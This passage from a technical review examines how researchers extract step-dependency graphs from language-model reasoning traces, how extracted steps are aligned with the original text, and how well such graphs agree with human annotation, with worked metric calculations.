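A single list of edges is more practical when the trace is short and tidy. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, have the source model write its reasoning as at most ten numbered steps, so they need no segmentation. They then ask an extractor for the direct dependencies of every step, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Part of the reply for the counting example might be:

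```json
{"dependencies": [
  {"step_id": "S6", "uses": [{"id": "S5", "confidence": 0.4}]},
  {"step_id": "S7", "uses": [{"id": "S4", "confidence": 1.0},
                             {"id": "S6", "confidence": 1.0}]}
]}
```

A premise scores 1.0 if the step states it or plainly applies it. Implied links score lower, and the extractor leaves out any below 0.3. S5 is a good candidate for a middling score because it prompted the count in S6 but supplied no number for it. S2 doesn't appear under S7 because the instructions exclude indirect links.

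This method, called CRAFT, is meant to combine five traces on the same problem into a better one. For each arrow, a program takes a weighted average of the confidence score (70%) and a measure of how many words the two steps share (30%). It then averages the result over the five traces, counting any trace that lacks the arrow as zero, and drops arrows that average less than 0.3. An arrow found in only one trace can average at most 0.2, so the program drops it however high its confidence score.

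Liu and colleagues also request every dependency in one reply. Their formal definition allows two minimal supports for S7, but they instruct the extractor to include an earlier step if the later one actually used its result, which favours {S4, S6}. The extractor must also give a reason for each choice, which a human checker can examine. However, the required format puts the reason after the list of steps. Because a model writes its output in order, the extractor can only use the reason to justify steps it has already chosen, unless it thinks before it replies.

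Xiong and colleagues keep the number of steps down instead. They cut the trace at blank lines and have DeepSeek-V3 merge neighbouring pieces into larger steps. The model produces several versions, and a program keeps the one with the best score. A version scores well if the pieces within each step are similar in meaning, neighbouring steps differ, and the average step is close to a target length. The target comes from a rule of thumb that a trace with M pieces should have about √M steps, with a minimum of 3 and a maximum of 30.

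The number of nodes therefore depends partly on this formula. If each step of the counting example were a separate piece, the target would be three steps after merging. The model might keep S1 separate, merge S2 to S4, and merge S5 to S8. One failed step out of three would give a Failed-Step Fraction of 0.33, and most of the correction would be hidden inside a single node.

Merging makes it feasible to ask about every pair in one prompt, since 30 steps have only 435 pairs. Xiong and colleagues repeat the prompt until the standard error of the proportions of "support", "contradict" and "independent" answers is at most 0.05 for every pair, or until they reach a fixed maximum number of repeats. If a pair's answers are split evenly between "support" and "independent", the standard error after R repeats is √(0.25/R), so one such pair could require 100 repeats of the whole prompt. They then add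 a support arrow if the share of "support" answers exceeds the share of "contradict" answers by at least 0.4. A pair can therefore get an arrow when only 40% of the answers are "support" and the other 60% are "independent".

In LCoT2Tree, the method of Jiang and colleagues, a model summarises the trace as a series of solution stages and assigns each thought to one of them. A program then builds the tree from the stage numbers, so the model is never asked which thoughts depend on which, however long the trace is. But a thought with the wrong stage number ends up under the wrong parent, and later thoughts may attach to it there. Feng and colleagues count six rounds of prompting in LCoT2Tree and offer their single prompt as a simpler alternative.

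### What extraction costs, and what happens when it fails

Lee and colleagues report spending $1,033 on their first pass and $1,572 on a second, or about a cent per step. They needed the second pass because 289 of the 1,260 traces failed three times in a row in the first, which they blame on an unstable connection to Gemini Pro. They used the cheaper Gemini Flash throughout for those traces.

The second pass used a cheaper model on less than a quarter of the traces, yet it cost more than the first, partly because it read many more tokens (754 million against 442 million). That is about 2.6 million tokens per trace, compared with less than half a million for each trace that succeeded the first time, which suggests that the failed traces were much longer than the rest. Long traces would also be more likely to fail, because they need more queries. If one query in a thousand failed permanently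 and a single failure spoiled the graph, 37% of traces with 456 nodes would fail, but only 3% of those with 29.

The reported prices are also inconsistent. At the rates that Lee and colleagues quote for Flash, the second pass should have cost about $393, but the cost they report matches the rates for Pro. The true total may therefore be closer to $1,400 than to $2,600.

The failures could matter more than the cost. If the longest traces failed most often, more of their edges came from Flash, which was worse at finding edges in the researchers' own tests. Differences between long and short traces in this dataset could then partly reflect the change of extractor. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by analysing only responses that follow the required format and yield a graph. This keeps the extractor the same but excludes the traces that were hardest to process, which may not be typical.

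Cost is one reason to use a single prompt. Feng and colleagues analysed about 80,000 traces. If these were about as long as Lee and colleagues' traces, running the staged pipeline on them would have cost between $90,000 and $165,000.

### Valid code, wrong graph

Every graph that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for Feng and colleagues compiled without error, so no trace dropped out. But compiling is not evidence that the graphs were right. Graphviz checks only the code's syntax, for instance that brackets close and that arrows join two names, and does not compare the graph with the trace.

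The code for the counting example has nine nodes, each either blue or pink, which allows 512 colourings. Each of the 36 pairs of nodes may or may not have a forward arrow, which allows about 69 billion sets of arrows. Combined, these give some 35 trillion different graphs. Graphviz would accept all of them, but only a handful are defensible readings of the trace.

Graphviz even accepts some typing errors. If the extractor wrote `s44 -> s7` instead of `s4 -> s7`, Graphviz would create a new node called `s44`. Nodes in the code above are blue by default, so the error would add a successful step that the trace doesn't contain.

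Checks on JSON output can be stricter. A program can reject a label that isn't on the list, a node that doesn't exist or an arrow that runs backwards. This catches impossible graphs, but a strict format can also hide a mistake. Suppose the extractor labels S5, the remark about double counting, as Reasoning when it should be a Reflection. The edge from S4 should be labelled "negative", but the format allows that label only on edges into a Reflection. The extractor may choose "infer" instead, which would pass every check but wrongly mean that S5 builds on S4 rather than criticises it. With a free choice of labels, the extractor might have answered "negative", and the clash with the node's type would have exposed the error.

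Confidence scores measure the extractor's confidence and repeated sampling measures its consistency, so neither shows whether an arrow is correct. If the extractor wrongly labels S1 as a premise of S2 in every sample, the standard error for that arrow is zero.

Checking whether a graph is right requires comparing it with the trace. Feng and colleagues write that their graphs generally match the steps in the text, and they show one example. They also report 90% agreement with human labels, but on a different task, in which another model marked the passages that review earlier work. That check did not cover the graphs' nodes, colours or arrows.

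## How are extracted steps matched to the original text?

It is easier to check a graph against its trace if every node points to an exact passage. The short labels that extractors write don't do this. Written out, the trace of the counting example might read:

> List them: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15, 18... this will take too long. Count the multiples of 3 below 100: there are 33. Count the multiples of 5 below 100: there are 19. So the answer is 33 + 19 = 52. Wait, that counts the multiples of 15 twice. Count the multiples of 15 below 100: there are 6. So subtract them: 52 − 6 = 46. The answer is 46.

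Three of these sentences would fit a node labelled "count multiples". This ambiguity doesn't prevent anyone from drawing the graph or computing the Failed-Step Fraction, which needs only the nodes and their colours. But researchers need to know where each attempt starts and ends if they want to measure how much of the text went into failed attempts, delete an attempt and see how the model continues without it, or read the passage that a pink node represents.

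### Quoting the first 20 words

For their branch-cutting experiment, Feng and colleagues had the extractor add a list of node names, each with a quotation of the first 20 words of its step. A program then searched the trace for each quotation by *n-gram matching*, which compares runs of n consecutive words instead of the whole quotation, so a quotation with small errors can still be matched.

Suppose the extractor quotes S2 as "Count multiples of 3 below 100: there are 33", leaving out "the". An exact search finds no match. With n = 3, the quotation contains seven three-word runs, and six of them occur in S2. S3 and S6 each contain only two ("below 100 there" and "100 there are"), so the program picks S2. Longer quotations are safer because one wrong word changes at most three runs, and a 20-word quotation has 18.

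Feng and colleagues don't report which n they used, how close a match had to be, or how often the extractor misquoted. Some misquotation was likely, because their instructions are hard to follow exactly. They ask the extractor to preserve line breaks and to keep each entry on a single line, and one of the two sample quotations has 23 words.

The list gives only the opening words of each step, so a step presumably ends where the next one starts. If the extractor omitted S5, the passage for S4 would also include "Wait, that counts the multiples of 15 twice", and nothing in the output would reveal the omission. All the steps in this trace are shorter than 20 words, so a quotation of exactly 20 words from the start of S5 would include all of S6 and the first two words of S7. This does little harm because the program needs only the starting point. But in a 500-word step, the quotation would cover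 only 4% of the text, and a second attempt could go unnoticed in the rest.

To delete a failed branch, the program removes the text from the start of the branch through its failed steps. It locates the start using the starting node that the extractor identifies for each pink node. The prompt defines this starting node as the most recent successful node, where the failed path split off, but also specifies that the next attempt should resume from the node just *before* it, which is not quite consistent.

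Suppose the model had found the 33 multiples of 3, started to list the multiples of 5, then given up and counted them instead. Under the first definition, the failed branch starts at S2, so a program that deletes from S2 onwards would remove the 33 along with the abandoned list. Under the second, the branch starts after S2, because the next attempt resumes from S2, and the program would keep the 33. Feng and colleagues describe the shortened trace as the steps up to the failed branch, which suggests that they meant to keep S2.

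In the original example, the abandoned list branches off from the problem node. The prompt's sample entry for that node quotes the user's question, which is not part of the trace, so a search of the trace should find no match. A program should then start the deletion at the beginning of the trace.

### Splitting first, then aligning

ReasoningFlow needs the full text of every step, not just its opening. Lee and colleagues first split each trace into paragraphs because models returned overlong or mismatched steps when given the whole trace. Splitting also means the program searches for a misquoted step in only one paragraph, where fewer similar sentences could be mistaken for it.

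The model is instructed to preserve all punctuation and line breaks, but its copies still differ from the original, often in spaces or in the symbols of TeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. One likely cause is the JSON format of the reply, where a backslash has a special meaning. If the model writes the TeX command `\times` without doubling the backslash, the program that reads the reply will turn `\t` into a tab.

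For the steps that don't match exactly, Lee and colleagues choose the alignment with the greatest total *longest common subsequence*. This is the longest series of characters that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. In symbols, let T be the unmatched text, with n characters, and let q₁, …, qₖ be the misquoted steps in order. A natural way to set up the problem is to choose cut points 0 = c₀ ≤ c₁ ≤ … ≤ cₖ = n that maximise

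LCS(q₁, T from c₀ to c₁) + … + LCS(qₖ, T from cₖ₋₁ to cₖ)

Here is a small case, counted in words and symbols instead of characters. The trace contains S4 and S5:

> So the answer is 33 + 19 = 52. Wait, that counts the multiples of 15 twice.

The extractor returns "The answer is 33 + 19 = 52" and "Wait, this counts multiples of 15 twice". It dropped "So" from the first step, and in the second it changed "that" to "this" and dropped "the". The program has to find the point in the original text where the first step ends and the second begins.

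| Cut the original after | Matches with first step | Matches with second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "=" | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| "52" | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| "Wait" | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| "counts" | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The cut after "52" has the highest score and is correct. The program can then replace both misquotations with the exact text from the trace.

With more steps, there are too many combinations of cuts to try them all: 200 words can be divided into ten steps in more than a quadrillion ways. *Dynamic programming* avoids this by adding one step at a time. For each position in the text, the program stores the best score for fitting the first step before that position. It then uses those scores to find the best fit for the first two steps, and so on. Fitting ten steps to 200 words this way takes about 200,000 comparisons between a step and a stretch of text.

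Several cuts can tie for the highest score. If the extractor had also dropped "Wait" and returned "This counts multiples of 15 twice", the cuts after "52", "Wait" and "that" would all score 13. An arbitrary tie-breaking rule would then determine whether "Wait" belongs to the answer or to the objection.

### Where matching goes wrong

Traces often repeat phrases, because models restate the problem and redo calculations. S2, S3 and S6 all begin with "Count the multiples of", so the first four words would not distinguish them. A longer quotation usually does, unless the model repeats a whole sentence. In that case, the order of the steps helps, because if S2 and S4 have clear matches, S3 must lie between them. A program that works from left to right without revising earlier matches can still make serious errors. For example, matching S2 to the sentence for S6 would leave no room for S3, S4 and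 S5. Dynamic programming compares complete alignments, so it would normally reject that one.

*Paraphrases* are harder to match. Suppose the extractor describes S5 as "Notices the multiples of 15 were counted twice". Two of the description's six three-word runs occur in S5 ("the multiples of" and "multiples of 15"), but both also occur in S6, so n-gram matching can't distinguish S5 from S6. Longest common subsequence scores S5 slightly higher because it also counts "twice".

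Altered notation affects word matching more than character matching. If the extractor writes "33 + 19 = 52" without spaces, a program that splits text at spaces counts one word instead of five, but the character match barely changes. Character matching does worse when the extractor rewrites a TeX fraction as 1/3, because little more than the digits will match. Removing symbols before the comparison helps with both problems, but it also removes the difference between 52 − 6 and 52 + 6.

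Skipped passages are easy to detect if the extractor has to copy all of the text. A program can join a paragraph's steps and compare the result with the original to find any missing sentences. This check isn't possible if the extractor copies only the opening words of each step.

If the extractor invents a step, that step has no correct position in the trace, but an alignment program will still assign it one unless the program requires a minimum match score. For example, the extractor might add "Check the result by listing all 46 numbers" when the model never did this, and the best match might be just the word "the". The program should instead report that no passage matches, because a node without source text is a serious error in the graph.

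N-gram matching works better than ordered alignment when quotations are out of order. If the extractor lists S6 before S5, a program that searches for each quotation separately will find both and show that they were swapped. Ordered alignment will fail to match at least one of them correctly, and may match it to a few unrelated words instead.

### How often models misquote

Lee and colleagues don't report how often their extractor miscopied a step. The closest measurements come from medical question answering. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections of clinical guidelines and asked for a short verbatim quotation with each claim. Their check of the quotations ignored differences in capitals, formatting and minor symbols, and allowed an ellipsis in the middle. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed, as did 98.9% of Claude Sonnet 5's, but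 only 69.0% of those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *VetScore*, using six models and veterinary research articles, and also counted only exact matches. The match rate ranged from 42% for Mistral Small 4 to 93% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The excerpts averaged 128 characters, or roughly 20 words, about as long as the quotations Feng and colleagues requested.

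These models could choose which sentences to quote, but an extractor must quote the opening of every step, including steps full of equations, so the rates for traces could be lower. Even at a 98.9% pass rate per quotation, a trace with 100 steps has only a 33% chance of containing no misquotations, assuming errors are independent. Fuzzy matching will repair most of these errors if they are small.

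Some quotation errors are substantial. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), GPT-5 had to return the last three sentences of a speaker's passage in a transcript, a task similar to finding the end of a step. It succeeded more than 90% of the time, but it sometimes joined sentences that were not next to each other in the source. Each part of such a quotation matches the source exactly, but in a different place, so the quotation doesn't identify a single passage.

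### Numbering the units beforehand

If the steps are already numbered, the extractor doesn't need to quote them. Liu and colleagues have the source model write numbered steps, then relabel them S1, S2 and so on, and ask the extractor to list dependencies by number. They also tell the extractor not to invent steps. A program can enforce that rule by rejecting any number that doesn't match an existing step, which is much simpler than deciding whether a quotation is close enough to the original text.

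A trace without numbered steps must first be divided into them. Liu and colleagues tested this by letting the source model write freely, then having DeepSeek V4 Pro group the text into consecutive steps with the original wording and order preserved. The extractor then received the numbered passages. ReasoningFlow also uses numbered passages after segmentation, so in later stages the model outputs only node numbers and labels. Both methods still require a model to copy the text, but only once, and a program can check the copy before edge extraction begins.

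Wrong step numbers are hard to spot. If the extractor writes S3 when it means S2, the result is still a valid reference to a real step, whereas a garbled quotation is visibly wrong. Kartáč and colleagues asked for both a quotation and the line numbers where it appears in the source, which let them detect when a quotation was genuine but its line numbers were wrong. An extractor could do the same for a trace by giving each step's number and its first few words.

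The larger problem is that the extractor can't correct a bad boundary. If a program numbers the sentences of a trace, "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" is one unit, and no later prompt can separate the conclusion from the plan to check it. Smaller units would allow the split, and the extractor could join them where necessary by giving a range, such as units 7 to 9. But two extractors may choose different ranges, which brings back some of the freedom that numbering was supposed to remove.

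Fixed boundaries work best when the text already marks them. For example, the record of an AI agent's run usually marks where each message, tool call and reply begins. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) uses rules rather than a model to convert records in six such formats into lists of steps. On 40 runs that other researchers had divided by hand, it reproduced all 235 units. An ordinary chain of thought has blank lines and full stops but no markers of this kind, so dividing it takes more judgement.

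### Where people and models draw the boundaries

Even when each step is perfectly aligned with its words, the extractor may have divided the trace in the wrong places. Lee and colleagues compared automatic boundaries with those a person had drawn for the same traces. They found that 95.6% of the mismatches were one-to-many, meaning that one side had kept a sentence whole and the other had divided it. This is expected, since no ReasoningFlow node should be longer than a sentence. In 64.2% of these one-to-many mismatches, the model split a sentence that the person had left whole (*over-segmentation*), and in the other 35.8% the person split a sentence that the model had left whole.

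Out of every 100 mismatches, about 61 add nodes to the graph and 34 remove them. If each adds or removes one node, the model's graph gains a net 27 nodes. How much that matters depends on how common mismatches are, which Lee and colleagues don't report.

They judge from examples that the mismatches have little effect on the overall structure of the graph. When a model splits a sentence, an arrow joins the two halves, and the links to the rest of the graph stay much the same. Splits should therefore matter little when checking whether one step leads to another, such as whether an error reaches the final answer. They matter more for path length, which can grow with every split, and for any measure that counts nodes.

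The Failed-Step Fraction is partly protected because it is a ratio. Suppose its value is f with the human boundaries, and that the model's boundaries multiply the number of failed steps by a and the number of other steps by b. The new value is

af / (af + b(1 − f))

If a and b are equal, they cancel and the fraction stays at f. If f is 0.2 and the model produces 50% more failed steps but the same number of other steps, the fraction rises to 0.27. Uneven splitting is plausible because sentences that combine a result with a doubt about it are natural places to split, and they may be more common in lines of work that are later dropped. The mismatch figures don't show whether this happens, since Lee and colleagues didn't break them down by whether a step had failed. The figures also don't apply directly to the graphs of Feng and colleagues, where a step can be much longer than a sentence and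 boundaries have more room to differ.

Aligning steps with the text makes it possible to measure the failed share of the text instead of the nodes. In the counting trace, the abandoned list takes up 15 of the 74 words and symbols, or 0.20. Splitting the list into two nodes raises the Failed-Step Fraction but doesn't change this share. However, a wordy failure then counts for more than a brief one, and Feng and colleagues turned to graphs partly because measures based on length don't separate wordiness from the quality of the reasoning.

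## How well do extracted graphs agree with human annotation?

Researchers can test an extracted graph by having people annotate the same trace and comparing the results. The score depends heavily on how those people worked. For the edges of ReasoningFlow graphs, for example, Lee and colleagues report a score of 0.65 from people who annotated traces themselves and 0.87 from a person who corrected the extractor's output. The score also depends on the measure used.

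### Calculating agreement

Take the seven edges of the counting example as the reference, and suppose an extractor draws eight. It misses the edge from S5 to S6 and adds two that aren't in the reference, from S1 to S2 and from S2 to S7. Six of its eight edges are right, so its precision is 6/8, or 0.75. It found six of the seven true edges, so its recall is 6/7, or 0.86. The F1 score combines the two:

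F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.86 / (0.75 + 0.86) = 0.80

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so it is hard to get a high F1 by raising only one of them. An extractor that linked all 28 pairs of steps would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.25. Its F1 would be 0.40, while the ordinary average of the two would be 0.63.

Unlike F1, Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. The correction is easiest to see when there are only two labels. Feng and colleagues, for example, compared a model with human annotators on whether passages of a trace make progress or review earlier work.

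| | Other annotator: progress | Other annotator: review |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator: progress | 53.8% | 10.2% |
| One annotator: review | 1.2% | 34.8% |

Kappa comes out the same whichever annotator is in the rows. The two agree on 53.8% + 34.8% = 88.6% of the passages. One of them uses "progress" 64% of the time and the other 55%, so if both handed out labels at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.64 × 0.55 + 0.36 × 0.45 = 51.4%. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they actually achieved:

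kappa = (0.886 − 0.514) / (1 − 0.514) = 0.77

That is good agreement, but the errors mostly go in one direction. One annotator puts the share of review at 45% and the other at 36%, a difference that matters if the goal is to measure that share. The check did not cover Feng and colleagues' graphs.

Raw agreement is nearly useless for edges, because most pairs of steps have no edge. A trace with 60 steps has 1,770 pairs of steps. If 100 of them have an edge, an annotator who marks no edges at all agrees with the reference on the other 1,670 pairs, or 94%. This empty graph has zero recall, and its kappa is also zero because the agreement expected by chance is 94% too.

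Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the counting example, the extractor and the reference differ on 3 of 28 pairs, or 0.107. Pooling both sets of answers gives 15 "edge" and 41 "no edge" answers, 56 in total. The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two answers drawn at random from this pool differ, which is 2 × 15 × 41 / (56 × 55) = 0.399. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.107/0.399 = 0.73. Kappa for the same graph is also 0.73. Alpha has the practical advantage that it works with more than two annotators, even if each annotates only some of the traces.

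Both measures can give a high score for edges to a program that ignores what the steps say. "Chance" here means scattering the same number of edges at random over all pairs, but most real edges join steps that are close together. A program that links every step of the counting example to the one before it gets five of the seven edges right, for an F1 of 0.71 and a kappa of 0.62. The effect is probably smaller in long traces, where neighbouring pairs are a tiny share of the total, but a chance-corrected score still doesn't measure how much the extractor understood.

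### People who annotate from scratch

Multiple annotators had tested only three of the six schemas that Lee and colleagues list: PARC, *Thought Anchors* and their own ReasoningFlow.

ReasoningFlow reports agreement on 31 traces, annotated by four of its authors, in which QwQ-32B-Preview answered questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Two people annotated each trace separately. One author had already divided the traces into steps, so both annotators labelled the same nodes. For each pair of steps, they chose one of the 14 edge labels or no edge. Agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.885 for node labels (1,657 nodes) and 0.919 for edges (122,630 pairs).

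Under Krippendorff's usual rule of thumb, scores above 0.8 are reliable and those between about 0.67 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. The human scores are well above 0.8. But the annotators also wrote the schema, and people working only from the written guide might well agree less. The fixed boundaries also removed one source of disagreement.

The annotators then discussed their differences and used them to improve the guide and the examples in the extractor's prompt. Five models annotated the same traces, using the human step boundaries.

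| Annotators compared | Node F1 | Edge F1 | Node alpha | Edge alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini and people | 0.792 | 0.425 | 0.741 | 0.444 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and people | 0.811 | 0.535 | 0.749 | 0.576 |
| GPT-5.1 and people | 0.833 | 0.574 | 0.761 | 0.604 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and people | 0.865 | 0.583 | 0.820 | 0.607 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and people | 0.859 | 0.646 | 0.812 | 0.677 |
| Two people | n/a | n/a | 0.885 | 0.919 |

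The alpha columns allow a direct comparison between models and people. The best model comes fairly close to human agreement on node labels but not on edges. Two people disagree about edges 8% as often as chance would predict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and a person disagree 32% as often. All five models have newer successors, which may do better, but these are the scores of the models that produced the published dataset.

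If the extractor draws about as many edges as the human annotators do, an F1 of 0.646 means that roughly a third of its edges are wrong and it misses roughly a third of the true ones. An edge that joins the right steps but has the wrong label counts as wrong. Lee and colleagues don't report a separate score that ignores labels, so we can't tell how much better the extractor is at finding whether one step leads to another.

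Scores would probably be lower on the 1,260 machine-annotated traces. The extractors were given human step boundaries in the test but not afterwards. The researchers also used the same 31 traces to improve the prompt, pick the best of the five models and score it. More importantly, the test traces were short, averaging about 53 labelled nodes compared with 456 for QwQ-32B on AIME problems, and none came from the debating task that the larger dataset includes. Gemini 3 Flash, which drew the edges wherever the first pass failed, had an edge F1 of only 0.583 in the test.

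### People who correct the extractor's output

Annotating from scratch is slow, so researchers often show a reviewer the extracted graph and ask for corrections. Mukherjee and colleagues validated their graphs this way, as did Zeng and colleagues. Lee and colleagues did the same for 30 of their machine-annotated traces, ten from each of their three datasets. A single reviewer could change labels and add or remove edges, but not move step boundaries. Measured against the corrected graphs, the original graphs had an F1 of 0.909 for nodes and 0.869 for edges.

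The node score is only 0.04 higher than with from-scratch annotation, but the edge score is 0.22 higher. The researchers describe the higher scores as judgments of acceptability and expect that annotating these traces from scratch would have produced lower scores. Part of the increase may come from reviewers accepting what is already on the page.

Part of the improvement could come from the sample. The 30 reviewed traces include arguments about debating topics and traces from non-reasoning models, which can be very short. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, averaged 29 nodes on the debating task. But the sample also includes competition mathematics, where traces are longest. The gap between the score and a perfect 1 shrank by a third for nodes and by nearly two thirds for edges, whereas a sample that was easier all round should have reduced both gaps about equally. The sample might still be easier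 for edges in particular.

Another part could be legitimate. In the counting example, S7 can rest on S4 and S6, or on S2, S3 and S6. If the reference has the first set and the extractor draws the second, it adds two edges and misses one, so its F1 is 0.80. That is exactly the score of the careless graph described earlier, although this one is defensible. A fair reviewer would leave it alone, and its score would be 1. But such cases can't be very common, or the two human annotators would have disagreed about edges more often than they did. (They had shared conventions to help them choose, which the extractor may have followed less consistently.)

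A rough estimate of the errors left after review assumes that the two samples were equally hard, that every mismatch was a real error, and that the extractor drew as many edges as a person would. Out of 1,000 edges, the extractor would then get 646 right, draw 354 wrong ones and miss 354 true ones. If a reviewer fixed every error, the extractor's F1 against the corrected graph would be 0.646. An F1 of 0.869 would mean that the reviewer fixed only 131 errors of each kind, or 37%, and left the other 63%. By the same calculation, the reviewer would have fixed about two thirds of the errors in node labels.

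These assumptions are crude. Some mismatches were surely defensible readings, which would lower the 63%, while a harder second sample would raise it. Separating these causes would require annotating the same traces both ways, which Lee and colleagues did not do. Still, I would not treat 0.869 as an estimate of how often the edges are right.

Correction-based review tests precision much better than recall. A reviewer can check an extracted edge by rereading the two steps it joins. Missing edges don't appear in the graph, so finding one means going back over all the earlier steps.

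Lee and colleagues also used a model to label errors in their graphs. It judged whether each reasoning step was correct, given the steps up to two edges away. The researchers then checked 153 steps that the model had flagged in 50 traces and found 94 clear errors, 29 partial errors and 30 steps that weren't errors. So 61% of the flags were right, or 80% if partial errors are counted. The check didn't cover errors that the model had missed.

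### Four smaller checks

Two of the other studies with human checks, by Banfi and colleagues and by Ríos-García and colleagues, were described earlier. Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, extracts graphs from models' diagnoses of difficult medical cases, with edges that show which findings support or count against each diagnosis. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, label what AI agents do at each step. They draw no edges, but their labels resemble the node labels of a reasoning graph.

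| Study | Who annotated | Did they see the extractor's labels? | Sample | Agreement with extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banfi and colleagues | One author, one outsider, one Claude model | No | 95 pairs of steps from 3 traces | 85.3%, kappa 0.82 |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | Three domain experts | Yes | 25 of 626 traces | 95.7% |
| Patel | The author, a physician | Yes | 30 of 750 graphs | Edge precision 98.4%, recall 94.8% |
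| Zhao and colleagues | One person | Not stated | 56 steps from 8 agent runs | Kappa 0.30 |

The kappa of 0.82 looks like strong evidence that extracted edges agree with human annotation, especially as the extractor was a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. It measures the extractor's agreement with a majority vote of two people and a language model. Including the language model's vote made little difference, since the extractor's kappa was 0.83 with the author alone and 0.77 with the outsider alone. The extractor agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa 0.81).

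The kappa that Banfi and colleagues report doesn't carry over to the whole graph, because their sample doesn't reflect how often each label occurs. The three traces have 4,776 pairs of steps, and the researchers sampled 95 of them so that most of the extractor's labels appeared about equally often. Only 19 were pairs that the extractor had left unlinked, and the panel saw a link in 3 of those. That error rate would make recall very low in a sparse graph. If the extractor links 100 of the 1,770 pairs in a 60-step trace and misses a link in 3 out of every 19 of the rest, it misses 264 edges and its recall is about 26%. If it links half of all pairs, the same rate gives a recall of about 86%. Three cases out of 19 are far too few to estimate the rate precisely.

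The sample also contains only one pair that the extractor labelled as a repetition, the label used to decide which steps to merge. Banfi and colleagues explain that repetitions occur mostly in long traces, which were too costly to annotate.

The 95.7% reported by Ríos-García and colleagues is an approval rate: experts reviewed nodes and edges that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already produced and approved that share of them. The experts agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, and the researchers conclude that the extractor performs within the range of human judgment. But we would expect the approval rate to be higher than the agreement rate if each reviewer rejected a few items and they rarely rejected the same ones.

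Cohen's kappa between the experts was 0.067, barely above chance. The first reviewer rejected 56 of 433 edges, about 13%, and the second rejected one. Their reported agreement implies that this edge wasn't among the 56. Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the rarity of rejections, which does depress kappa, and prefer an adjusted version called PABAK, which is 0.853. With two labels, however, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one. It assumes that chance agreement is 50%, but two reviewers who approve nearly everything would agree far more often than that by chance. The experts may be right that errors are rare, but the review doesn't show that they could recognise the same ones.

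An approval rate also doesn't measure missing edges. The prompt instructs the extractor to leave out an edge when in doubt, which should raise precision but lower recall. Missing edges would inflate the study's rate of ignored evidence.

Patel did check for missing edges, by identifying every reasoning relationship stated in each trace. Of the 1,783 edges in the 30 graphs, 1,754 were correct. Recall averaged 94.8% but ranged from 78% to 97% across traces. It was slightly lower for traces from a plain prompt (92.8%) than for those from a prompt that made the source model reflect in set phases (96.2%).

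These are the highest edge scores of any study here, partly because the task was easier. The extractor, GPT-5.4, had to record only explicit relationships, such as a statement that swollen lymph nodes are evidence against a diagnosis, and didn't have to work out which earlier calculation a number came from. The checking was also less demanding. The only reviewer was the physician who designed the schema, who could see the extracted graphs while reviewing, so the scores probably reflect some of the same leniency as the ReasoningFlow review. A second physician might have found other omissions.

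The agent labels of Zhao and colleagues are at the other extreme. Their extractor, GPT-OSS-120B, chose up to three short quotations from each step and assigned each one to one of ten groups of behaviour, such as planning or retrieval. One person did the same for 56 steps. The person chose 131 quotations and the model chose 140, which suggests that they worked separately. Kappa for individual groups ranged from −0.16 to 0.43. F1 was 0.45 for the ten groups and 0.30 for the 46 finer labels within them.

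With so few steps, the kappa for any one group is very uncertain, but some of the disagreements are large. The person marked 13 steps as involving memory and the model marked none. The person marked 7 steps as evaluation and the model marked 9, but the kappa of −0.16 implies that they never marked the same step. They also never agreed on a reflection step, although the person marked 6 and the model marked 2. The full dataset has 947,383 steps, so this check covers about one in 17,000.

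Nodes are not always easy to label. ReasoningFlow's annotators gave one label to each short unit, but a single step of an agent's run can combine a plan, a comment and a command, and each annotator has to decide which parts to label.

### Which labels fail, and why edges are harder

Extractors are best at recognising plain inferences. In the 95-pair study, the extractor found all 18 pairs that the panel called inferences, but only 13 of 17 that the panel called meta-reflection, where a step plans or checks the reasoning. In ReasoningFlow, Gemini 3.1 Pro's common mistakes include labelling Facts, Reflections and Conclusions as Reasoning. Human annotators had the same trouble to a lesser degree, and disagreed most often about whether a node was Reasoning or something else.

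These mistakes make the graph show more straightforward derivation, and less doubt and correction, than the trace contains. When the extractor mislabels a Reflection as Reasoning, it tends to lose the accompanying "negative" edge, and when it mislabels a Conclusion as Reasoning, it tends to lose an "attack" edge. This is a problem because doubt and correction are much of the reason to graph long traces.

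Node mistakes also help explain why edges score lower. If an extractor mislabels S5 as Reasoning and therefore labels the edge from S4 "infer" instead of "negative", that edge counts as both a wrong edge and a missing one, even though it joins the right steps. Mislabeling a node with several incoming edges can make all of their labels wrong.

The extractor also has many more options when choosing edges than when labeling nodes. There are eight node labels, and it can usually pick one by reading the step and its surroundings. For the edges into the 60th step, it has to choose a combination of the 59 earlier steps, and the relevant ones may be far back in the text.

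Ambiguity seems to be the lesser problem, at least for people who know the conventions. The ReasoningFlow annotators agreed slightly more on edges than on nodes. Their edge score may be inflated because most of the 122,630 pairs are far apart and obviously unrelated, but the extractor was scored on the same easy pairs and still scored well below them.

The Failed-Step Fraction depends entirely on which steps in a trace are labeled as abandoned, but none of these studies tested whether people agree with an extractor about which steps those are. Even high agreement might not make the fraction accurate. Suppose 10 of the 100 steps in a trace are failures, and an extractor correctly marks 9 of them but also marks 5 of the other 90. Its labels match the human annotator's on 94% of the steps, but the resulting fraction is 0.14 instead of 0.10.

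## Would another extractor, or the source model itself, give the same graph?

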